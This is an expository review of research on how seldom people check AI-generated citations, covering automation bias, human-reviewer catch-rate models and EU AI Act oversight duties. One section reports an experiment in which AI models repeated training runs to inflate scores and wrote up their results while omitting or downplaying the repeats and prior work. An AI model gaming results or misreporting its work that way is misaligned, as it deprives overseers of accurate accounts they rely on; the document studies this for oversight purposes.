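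Even people using AI for research seldom open the papers cited in its reports. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from Asta, a research assistant run by the Allen Institute for AI. One of its tools answers a scientific question with a report in several sections. Users followed a link to a paper from 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated as high quality, and from 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. Another tool returns a list of papers, and users followed a link from at least 15% of these lists, presumably because people who ask for papers want to read some.

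The figures for reports leave out users who clicked a citation only to see an excerpt from the paper, which may be enough to check a claim. They also leave out anyone who found the paper another way or already knew it.

People have checked more often in experiments. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a chatbot, which answered with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got web pages relevant to the answer, while others got random pages from other people's questions. The researchers counted a check whenever someone held the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address. This is a generous standard, because a web address may expose a random page but can't show whether a relevant page supports the answer. By this standard, people checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had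 citations, or 9.8%.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without telling them to look at the references. The students' rates of hovering over and clicking on references were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but they opened few sources even though their task was to judge accuracy.

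Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the highest rate, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and half came with links to three real and relevant web pages. People clicked at least one link for 318 of the 1,232 answers that had them. Individuals differed sharply, with 189 people never clicking and 45 clicking every time.

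| Study | Who | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 US adults, ordinary browsing | Clicking a source cited in the AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Haddad and colleagues | Users of an AI research assistant | Following a link to a paper | About 4–6% of reports |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 participants who saw citations | Holding the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers |
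| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates | Clicking a reference | About 12% at best |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 US adults | Clicking at least one of three links | 26% of answers |

Most of these percentages are for whole answers or pages, so people must check each individual source less often. If a report cites 20 papers and one reader in 20 follows a single link, then on average only one reader in 400 opens any given paper.

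People describe themselves as more careful than the logs suggest. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verify a chatbot's answers, and 14 said they always do. This is consistent with the logs, because someone who checks one answer in fifty does sometimes verify. Also, the most common way to verify was to look for more information online, which wouldn't be counted as a click on the AI's own sources.

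### How citations affect people who don't open them

A citation can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens the source. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults AI search results whose text was the same with and without references. Adding references raised people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it. Invented or broken references raised both as much as valid ones did.

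Ding and colleagues also conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their data support this only weakly. On a ten-point scale, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random ones scored 0.27 points lower, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. The ratings varied so much that a gain this small could easily be due to chance.

In the same experiment, the more people trusted an answer, the less they checked it, making about 0.06 fewer checks for each extra point of trust. Ding and colleagues think that doubt led people to check. But people could look at the citations before they rated their trust, so checking may also have lowered it. Strangely, those who looked at a random citation trusted the chatbot's next answers no less than before.

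By contrast, Li and Aral found that people who trusted the AI more clicked more, though they spent less time on the results. People may click because they are interested in the subject as well as because they doubt the answer, so those who click are not always checking it.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the sources were mostly accurate, providing them made people less likely to accept wrong answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 78% of people agreed with it if it gave no sources and 68% if it did. With an explanation, the figures were 83% and 77%. People who clicked on a source did best, but they were still right only 37.0% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 24.2% for people who saw the links and didn't click. Some of that gap may be because careful people are more likely to click. Few people opened the sources, and most of those who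 did still answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong.

People can barely tell right answers from wrong ones without opening a source. In an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer each, some with icons that named sources. On average, people rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on a five-point scale, and incorrect answers 3.63. One incorrect answer listed the maximum daily dose of a blood pressure drug as 7,400 mg, three times the maximum in the correct version. The source icons made little difference to people's first impressions, and none once people learned whether the answer was right.

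### How far this applies to experts

Most of these participants were lay people or students who lost nothing if they accepted a false answer. An expert has more to lose and knows better what a source should contain. Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among people without a college degree, so the average effect they report may overstate the effect on professionals. But experts also have less time, and they may feel able to judge an answer without opening its sources. The Asta logs, the closest evidence here to a record of researchers at work, show fewer clicks than the experiments with lay people. The evidence on lawyers is mostly court cases, which show individual failures but not how often lawyers check.

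In an experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw an AI's answer with excerpts from its sources, and had to rate whether each excerpt supported the answer before they could keep or change their own. Overall, the AI improved the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

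The risk was in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. When physicians judged that no excerpt supported the AI, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one excerpt seemed to support it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could have supported a wrong answer. Apparently, an excerpt about the right disease or drug was enough to persuade these physicians. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests that an expert who opens a source may not notice that it doesn't support the claim.

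### What a check costs and what it finds

The simplest reason not to check references is that most checks find nothing wrong. Zhao and colleagues estimated fabrication rates close to one reference in 300 for arXiv and PubMed Central. At that rate, if each check takes two minutes, finding one fabrication takes 300 checks, or ten hours, on average. Checking a paper's 40 references would take 80 minutes and have about a one-in-eight chance of finding a fabrication.

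More generally, if each check takes time t, a share p of the references is faulty, and the detection rate is d, then

time per find = t/(p × d).

The result depends heavily on where the references come from and what the checker looks for. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) puts the time to trace an ambiguous AI reference at two to five minutes. Its example is "Wolfe et al., 2016", which returns more than 600 results in PubMed. The table assumes that every check of a faulty reference reveals the fault.

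| What the checker looks for | Time per check | Share with the fault | Time per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references in published papers | 2 minutes | 1 in 300 | 10 hours |
| The same, when references are ambiguous | 5 minutes | 1 in 300 | 25 hours |
| Fabricated references from the best model that Topaz and colleagues tested without web search | 2 minutes | 1 in 10 | 20 minutes |
| Major quotation errors in medical papers | 10 minutes | 8 in 100 | About 2 hours |
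| The same, when the source is long or difficult | 1 hour | 8 in 100 | 12.5 hours |

Journal readers who never check whether the cited works exist are therefore using their time sensibly. The same habit is a mistake with references a chatbot has written from memory, because 20 minutes of checking should turn up a fabrication. Judging by the table, reading a published paper's sources can also reveal a fault sooner than confirming that they exist, because misdescribed sources are much more common than fabricated ones.

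Ten hours of checking may still be worthwhile if one false reference could get a lawyer fined or make a client lose the case. But the person who checks does all the work, and much of the benefit goes to later readers.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who clicked a source took 2.11 minutes per question and were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 1.08 minutes and 49.2% for those who did not. If clicking caused the whole difference, each additional correct answer took more than nine extra minutes, even though half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants received a flat $3.75, so they earned nothing for the extra time. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed about everyday use said they would click on a source, but probably not in a rush.

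### Automation bias

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute the bias to how people divide their attention. In their account, someone with several things to watch looks less closely at the one a machine seems to be handling.

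Professional experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each shown with a grade they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
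|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other studies also suggest that clinicians tend to follow software even when it is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in about a quarter of cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with about 20 trainee radiologists, found much less automation bias among those with more training, but the sample was too small to show how much less.

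Some experiments found far less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's suggestion was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those 120 (10%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. They changed their minds for the better only 29 times. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

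Evidence from a working clinic is also more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment and others did not. Software could not tell the two groups' notes apart, so the doctors who received the assessment evidently did not copy it wholesale. The comparison can't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

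The results vary too widely to give a single rate of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues built up participants' trust and then made nearly a third of the suggestions wrong, so their figures may be close to a worst case. These clinical tasks also differ from checking a reference. A radiologist who distrusts a suggestion already has the image on the screen, whereas a reader who distrusts a citation has to go and find the evidence. If anything, that extra work should make people more likely to accept what the AI gives them.

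### Why people miss rare faults

People searching for faults miss a larger share of them when faults are rare than when they are common, which is called the **prevalence effect**. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rayed bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

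The effect occurs among professionals too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

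Fabricated references in published papers are about as rare as cancers in breast screening, so a reviewer who skims a reference list for suspicious entries may well miss more of them than one who expects several. The comparison is limited because many misses in laboratory searches were hasty key presses, which people corrected if they had the chance (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007). A DOI that leads to the wrong paper is also a much clearer signal than a faint shape on an X-ray. Rarity probably matters more for whether people open a source at all, since someone whose last 200 checks found nothing has little reason to expect the next one to find a problem.

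Whether experts accept an AI's mistakes depends on more than how rare those mistakes are. The lung pathologists saw a wrong suggestion only about 2% of the time and adopted few of them, while the radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw many more and often followed them.

### When several people sign off

**Diffusion of responsibility** is the tendency of each person in a group to do less because others could act. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander intervention in emergencies* (1968), students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

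Checking a reference list is less like responding to an emergency than like the task in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023). Participants inspected images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected the same boards. Of the five defects the robot missed, people who worked alone found 4.2 on average, and people who worked with the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked over almost the whole of each board and said they had made an effort, but those who worked with the robot seem to have paid less attention because it had already done the job. Automation bias could also explain the result, since the partner was a machine.

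Sharing a task can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a reviewer working alone would open 20% of a paper's sources. If each of two reviewers opens a random 10% because the other is there, together they open 19%.

Several of the false citations in court came from people who relied on someone else's work. LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata* because Schwartz had done the research, and Bonar trusted cases that appeared in a court order. Journal reviewers have an even clearer reason to leave checking to someone else, since most researchers think it is the authors' job. These examples are consistent with diffusion of responsibility, but they can't prove it, because nobody knows whether the same people would have checked if working alone.

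### When people check more

People say they check more when an answer matters. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% gave an important or high-stakes subject as a reason to double-check an AI, and 52.2% said they did so before passing information on. In their experiment, people rated medical answers as slightly less accurate than answers about gardening or mathematics. Nobody in the experiment could open a source, however, so the lower ratings show only that people were more cautious.

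Doubt also seems to prompt checking, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the lower trust among people who checked. Kim and colleagues found that people who opened sources thought the AI had justified its answer less well. But doubt does not always lead people to open the sources. Some of Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, then gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million. People agreed with these answers less often but did not open the sources significantly more often.

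The evidence that knowledge makes people check is weaker. Chris Rudge investigated the Deloitte report because he knew his colleague's field well enough to find the book title odd. In the Asta logs, Haddad and colleagues found that users clicked on citations to see the evidence 27% more often by their fourth question than at their first, but this reflects experience with the tool, not with the subject. Ding and colleagues found no clear link between education and checking. Knowledge can also lead specialists to skip a check when a claim seems plausible to them.

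Checks prompted by doubt catch more faults only if the faulty answers look doubtful. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, they apparently did not. Among answers without an explanation, people opened a source for 27.9% of the wrong ones and 28.2% of the right ones. With an explanation, the figures were 22.1% and 25.0%. Fabricated references also usually look normal, so they give readers little reason for doubt.

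## How much a human reviewer can be expected to catch

Nobody has followed a large set of faulty sources past a series of human reviewers and counted how many each one stopped. But a rough estimate is possible from the check rates and detection rates that separate studies have measured. With c for the check rate and d for the detection rate, a reviewer's catch rate is

h = c × d.

If k people review the same text, a faulty source gets through only if all of them miss it. When their checks are independent, the share of faulty sources that gets through is

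(1 − h)ᵏ.

Suppose that a co-author, two peer reviewers and an editor each open 10% of a paper's sources, and that anyone who looks up a fabricated reference has a 90% chance of recognizing it. Each of them catches 9% of the fabricated references, and together they miss 0.91⁴, or 69%. These values are only illustrative. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people looked at the citations of about 10% of answers, a higher share than in most logs of ordinary use. The 90% is a guess, set below 100% because databases can contain false entries.

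Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because the same things put off every reviewer. The references look normal, the deadline is close, and everyone believes that checking is the authors' job. Suppose that in a share q of papers nobody checks anything, while in the others the four people behave as before. The share missed is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − h)ᵏ.

If q is 70%, the four reviewers miss 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.69, or 91%. Only part of the increase comes from reviewers neglecting the same papers, because the average check rate has also fallen from 10% to 3%. If the average stayed at 10%, with reviewers opening a third of the sources in the remaining papers, the four would miss 77%.

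The next table gives a range for each level of checking, assuming four independent reviewers and a detection rate of 90% for fabricated references and 50% for misdescribed sources. The 50% is roughly the rate at which the Skepthical software caught planted quotation errors when it had to open the sources. A human expert could do better or worse.

| Level of checking | Check rate | Fabricated references: one reviewer catches | Fabricated references: four miss | Misdescribed sources: one reviewer catches | Misdescribed sources: four miss |
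|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any | 2–5% | 2–5% | 83–93% | 1–3% | 90–96% |
| Spot checks | 10–20% | 9–18% | 45–69% | 5–10% | 66–81% |
| About half | 40–60% | 36–54% | 4–17% | 20–30% | 24–41% |
| Every source | 100% | 90% | 0.01% | 50% | 6% |

The last row is too optimistic about fabricated references. If one in ten has a false entry in Google Scholar that fools everyone who looks it up, four reviewers who check everything will still miss 10% of them. The model also assumes that reviewers pick sources at random and that somebody removes every fault they report. But specialists may do better than random if they recognize an odd title, and some faults stay in print after a reader reports them.

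### Working backwards from what survived

The model can also be used to estimate each reviewer's catch rate from the share of faults that survived. Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints were still in the journal versions. If four people independently had a chance to catch them, each caught 1 − 0.853^(1/4), or about 4%. If people detect 90% of the fabricated references they look up, each looked up slightly more than 4% of the references, or fewer than two in a list of 40.

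This result depends heavily on why the other 14.7% disappeared and on which papers the comparison left out. The table repeats the calculation under some alternative assumptions.

| Assumption | Share that four reviewers missed | Implied catch rate of each |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers caught every reference that disappeared | 85% | 4% |
| Authors would have dropped 10% of the references anyway | 95% | 1% |
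| Journals also rejected many affected papers, so that only 60% of the fabricated references got through | 60% | 12% |
| Nobody checked 70% of the papers | 51% of those in the other papers | 15%, in the other papers only |

The estimate also depends on the number of reviewers. If there were two chances to catch a reference instead of four, the 4% in the first row would become 8%. Either way, the survival figure suggests that an individual reviewer catches few fabricated references, but it doesn't show whether everyone checks a little or a few people check carefully and most never check.

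### Why so little checking was once enough

How many faults reach readers depends on the input as well as the reviewers. If p is the share of faulty sources in the manuscript and m is the share that reviewers miss, then

faults passed on = p × m.

Before chatbots, authors rarely cited works that did not exist. If 1 reference in 10,000 was fabricated and reviewers missed 91% of those, fewer than one fabricated reference per 10,000 would have reached print. Checking all 10,000 to stop it would not have been worth the time, so journals could get by with very little checking.

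The same reviewers would let through far more fabricated references if a language model wrote the list from memory. The best of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested without web search fabricated 10% of its references. If reviewers still miss 91% of these, 910 fabricated references per 10,000 get through. Reviewers would have to catch more than 99.9% to bring that number back below one. Xu and colleagues found higher fabrication rates, ranging from about 14% to about 95% depending on the model, in 375,440 references from 13 models across 40 areas of computer science.

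Web search reduces the number of fabricated references that reach reviewers. If a search tool cuts the rate of fabrication to 0.5%, the same reviewers let through about 46 fabricated references per 10,000 references. That is a twentieth of the number without search, but still about 50 times the number in the example with human authors.

Light checking has never kept quotation errors rare. Authors have long misdescribed their sources, and about 8% of the citations in published medical papers contain a major error of this kind. Invented works stayed rare under the same light checking only because few authors invented any.

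As fabricated references become more common, reviewers may look harder, and the prevalence effect suggests they should then miss a smaller share of them. But each reviewer sees little of the increase. If 0.39% of references are fabricated, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, a reviewer who looks up four references in every paper will come across a fabricated one about once in 64 papers.

### Why published rates do not reveal how much authors catch

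Zhao and colleagues list experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. In the four collections that the team audited, an estimated 0.21% to 1.91% of references were fabricated. This difference does not by itself show that authors catch nearly all fabricated references.

But most references in those papers probably never came from a language model. If s is the share that did, then

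published rate = s × p × m.

The same published rate fits very different values of m, depending on s. The table uses the 0.39% rate for arXiv and assumes that models fabricate 20% of the references they supply.

| Share of references from a model | Fabricated before anyone checks | Share missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 1% | 39% | 61% |
| 20% | 4% | 10% | 90% |
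| 100% | 20% | 2% | 98% |

Authors and moderators might therefore have caught almost everything or almost nothing. No one has measured s. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 87.2% of respondents used AI tools in their work, but someone who uses a chatbot only to correct grammar may take no references from it. The fabrication rate p is also uncertain because it varies with the model, the subject and whether web search is on.

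Zhao and colleagues regard the experimental rates as a likely upper bound on fabrication in practice, partly because the experiments leave out human checking. They are right, but the rates in practice are also lower because they include every reference that an author found without AI.

### What the law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human review of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

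The article requires overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations that use such systems, called deployers, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

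In terms of the model, most of these duties should help overseers recognize a fault and act on it. The warning about automation bias might also lead them to check more. But neither article sets a minimum share of outputs that a person must examine or of errors they must catch. An organization could appoint a trained overseer with full authority who looks closely at only one decision in fifty.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires a set number of reviewers and independent checks. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration or asylum work.

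These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were delayed. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

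The same regulation softened a wider duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The stricter requirement in Article 26 still covers the people who oversee high-risk systems.

Writing a journal article with a chatbot is not a high-risk use under the Act, so Article 14 would not have applied to most of the fabricated references found so far. Another article, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is more relevant. It requires anyone who uses AI to produce published text that informs the public on matters of public interest to label the text as AI-generated. No label is needed if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide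 turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

In its guidelines on this rule, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people who know the subject, which must at least include fact-checking. Spelling corrections, cursory approval and review by another AI system do not count. The exemption no longer applies if somebody uses AI to make a substantive change after the editor has signed off. A chatbot that adds a new reference while polishing a final draft, as may have happened to Topaz, could therefore end the exemption.

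In its guidelines, the European Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review. But peer reviewers rarely look up references, so many reviews might fail the guidelines' test of checking facts. The guidelines don't specify how many facts a reviewer must check, and it may be years before a court has to decide.

### What developers and journals ask of users

AI developers usually leave the checking to the user. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use told people to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. Users can check most easily, but the developer doesn't see whether they do.

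Many journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI. Xu and colleagues name *Nature*, *Science* and the engineering publisher IEEE among those that require it. The 2026 ICLR conference organizers also warned authors about fabricated citations. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to review AI output carefully because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong.

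If a paper declares AI use, its references may have a higher fault rate than usual, so a reviewer has good reason to look up more of them. The declaration does not remove any faults by itself. Finding the fabricated references in the retracted PNAS commentary would have required looking them up, whether or not the commentary declared the use of Copilot.

### Reviewing research that an AI has written

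When an AI system also does the research, the reviewer has to judge much more than the reference list. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. The team compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

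GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved none, but both write-ups made the results look better. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their logs show that both recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of its measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them.

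If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking successful in any one run, it has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A reviewer who sees only the best run cannot tell that there were nine others.

The write-ups also described the new methods at length, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the text was not directly untrue, but it left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it seems to have memorized, but did not mention where the idea came from.

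Reviewers who read every word of such a write-up would still usually miss the problem, because the evidence is in the logs. Litvak's AI reviewers had the same difficulty with information that was missing from the page. Looking up the references would not have helped much either, because part of the problem was the works that the models did not cite.

The Epoch team found these faults using the models' logs and a human result for comparison. It concluded that a person would need to check all of an AI's research carefully. This is encouraging evidence that a determined overseer can detect such faults, but doing so takes a lot of work. The experiment covers only one task and a few models, so it can't establish how often AI write-ups mislead. The task was also hard, so the models had more failures to misreport than they would have had on an easier one.

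*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a related test with even better-qualified reviewers. AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. These reviewers had already spent months on the same question, which few people overseeing AI research on something new will have done.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their work still needs real review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none completed any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

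### Whether references are a fair comparison

Experts' poor record of checking references may be weak evidence about people whose job is to oversee an AI system. A false reference seldom harms anyone directly, and journals don't tell their reviewers to look for one. An overseer under Article 26 will have training and an explicit duty to intervene. Airline pilots and nuclear plant operators also monitor machines for a living, and it would make little sense to judge them by how carefully they check references.

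On the other hand, references are unusually easy to check. Zhao and colleagues call science arguably the best case for finding invented content, because it has good databases, strong norms of citation and several layers of review. They expect similar errors in government reports, clinical notes and company records to be more common and harder to find. It is plausible that they are harder to find, since no database lists every claim in a policy memo. The claim that they are more common is a guess, because nobody has measured how many invented claims go into such documents.

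A duty to check should raise the check rate, but harder material lowers the detection rate. Which consideration matters more depends on the size of these two effects. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers who presumably read the whole paper found about 30% of the planted methodological errors. The table uses 30% as the detection rate for hard material and keeps 90% for fabricated references.

| Illustrative case | Check rate | Detection rate | Catch rate |
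|---|---|---|---|
| Journal reviewer, fabricated references | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Assigned overseer, fabricated references | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Assigned overseer, errors of method | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Assigned overseer with little time, errors of method | 20% | 30% | 6% |

With a detection rate of 30%, the overseer has to examine at least 30% of the output to do as well as the journal reviewer in the first row. That is not always possible. If a system produces 200 decisions a day and each takes ten minutes to examine properly, one person can examine only 48 of them, or 24%, in an eight-hour day.

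Experiments with clinicians suggest that people can miss many errors even when they are required to look for them. Chanda and colleagues had physicians assess an AI's sources, yet the physicians kept only 65% of their right answers (31 of 48) when the AI was wrong. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade only 45.5% of the time when the suggested grade was wrong.

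These figures are much better than 9%, which supports the view that assigned overseers catch more than journal reviewers do, at least when they examine every case. But they also mean that a single expert can miss a third or more of the errors in front of them. The references are much better evidence of what happens when checking is optional than of how well people check when they must.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

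The model so far counts only the errors that a reviewer catches. Reviewers can also reject correct output. If they wrongly change a share f of the correct outputs, and they put right every error they catch, the review improves accuracy only if

p × h > (1 − p) × f.

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors corrects 3 cases in 100. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 5% of the 90 correct outputs, this adds 4.5 errors, and accuracy falls. To improve accuracy, the reviewer must wrongly change fewer than 3.3% of the correct outputs. If the system is wrong in only 1% of cases and the reviewer still catches 30% of the errors, the limit drops to 0.3%.

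False alarms are less of a problem with references than with diagnoses. A doctor who overrides a correct diagnosis may harm a patient, but a reviewer who doubts a reference can ask the author for a copy of the work, and nothing is lost if it turns out to exist.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were better at the task than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. It also tended to do worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on those that involved creating something.

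As AI systems improve, they will outperform their human reviewers at more tasks, and this evidence suggests that routine second-guessing will then lower accuracy more often. But oversight isn't only meant to raise average accuracy. An overseer who adds a few small errors and stops one disaster may be worth having, yet would look like a failure in an experiment that scores every mistake equally. Participants in laboratory experiments have also usually had little time to learn when a particular system goes wrong.

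### Ben Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm even if they are well meant. Green examined 41 such policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The paper argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make it acceptable to use faulty algorithms without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to notice.

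Under the catch-rate model, an agency that overestimates its reviewers could make far more wrong decisions than it expects. Suppose it buys a system that is wrong in 5% of cases and assumes its staff will catch 90% of the errors. It then expects 0.5% of decisions to be wrong. If the staff catch only 9% of the errors, about 4.6% of decisions will be wrong, roughly nine times the rate the agency accepted.

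Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. This would move the burden of proof from the individual overseer to the institution.

One reply is that human reviewers are there for more than catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe other roles they can have, such as taking responsibility for a decision or treating the person it affects with dignity. Someone refused a benefit may reasonably want a human being to hear their case, even if that person seldom changes the result. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but a policy that relies on them to notice what an AI has made up still needs evidence that they will.

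The AI Act also meets part of Green's criticism, because it requires providers to design systems that people can oversee and deployers to choose suitable staff, rather than simply putting a person at the end of the process. Governance specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* add that oversight is not meant to be a catch-all. If an organization has other safeguards, even a reviewer who catches 10% of the remaining errors may be worth having. Green's objection is strongest where the reviewer replaces those safeguards. Article 14 itself doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, so an organization could comply with it without knowing that number.

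Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are often unreliable and asks how to design institutions to account for this. His proposals include having overseers justify their decisions and having several people decide together. The Act's requirement that two people separately verify a remote identification is a modest step in this direction, but it helps only if the checks really are separate, because a second person who simply confirms the first person's decision catches no additional errors.

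## What makes people check more, and what can check for them

If four reviewers each open only a tenth of the sources, they miss most faults. Software can take over some of the checks, and journals and courts can change what they ask of people. Software is most advanced at the simplest check, which is whether the cited work exists.

### How software looks for a cited work

Xu and colleagues wrote a program called CiteVerifier for their audit of AI and security papers. It first splits each reference into fields such as authors, title and year, using a language model if the ordinary parsing software fails. It then searches for the title in its record of references it has already verified, then in the computer science bibliography DBLP, then in Google Scholar, and finally on the open web. If nothing matches, the language model parses the reference again in case the first attempt garbled it,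 and the program repeats the search.

Finally, the program compares the cited title with the closest one it found. It counts the fewest single-character changes that would turn one title into the other, and accepts the reference if their similarity is above 0.9. Sakai and colleagues, who use the same cut-off, give the formula:

similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer title.

A 70-character title can therefore differ by about seven characters, or roughly one word.

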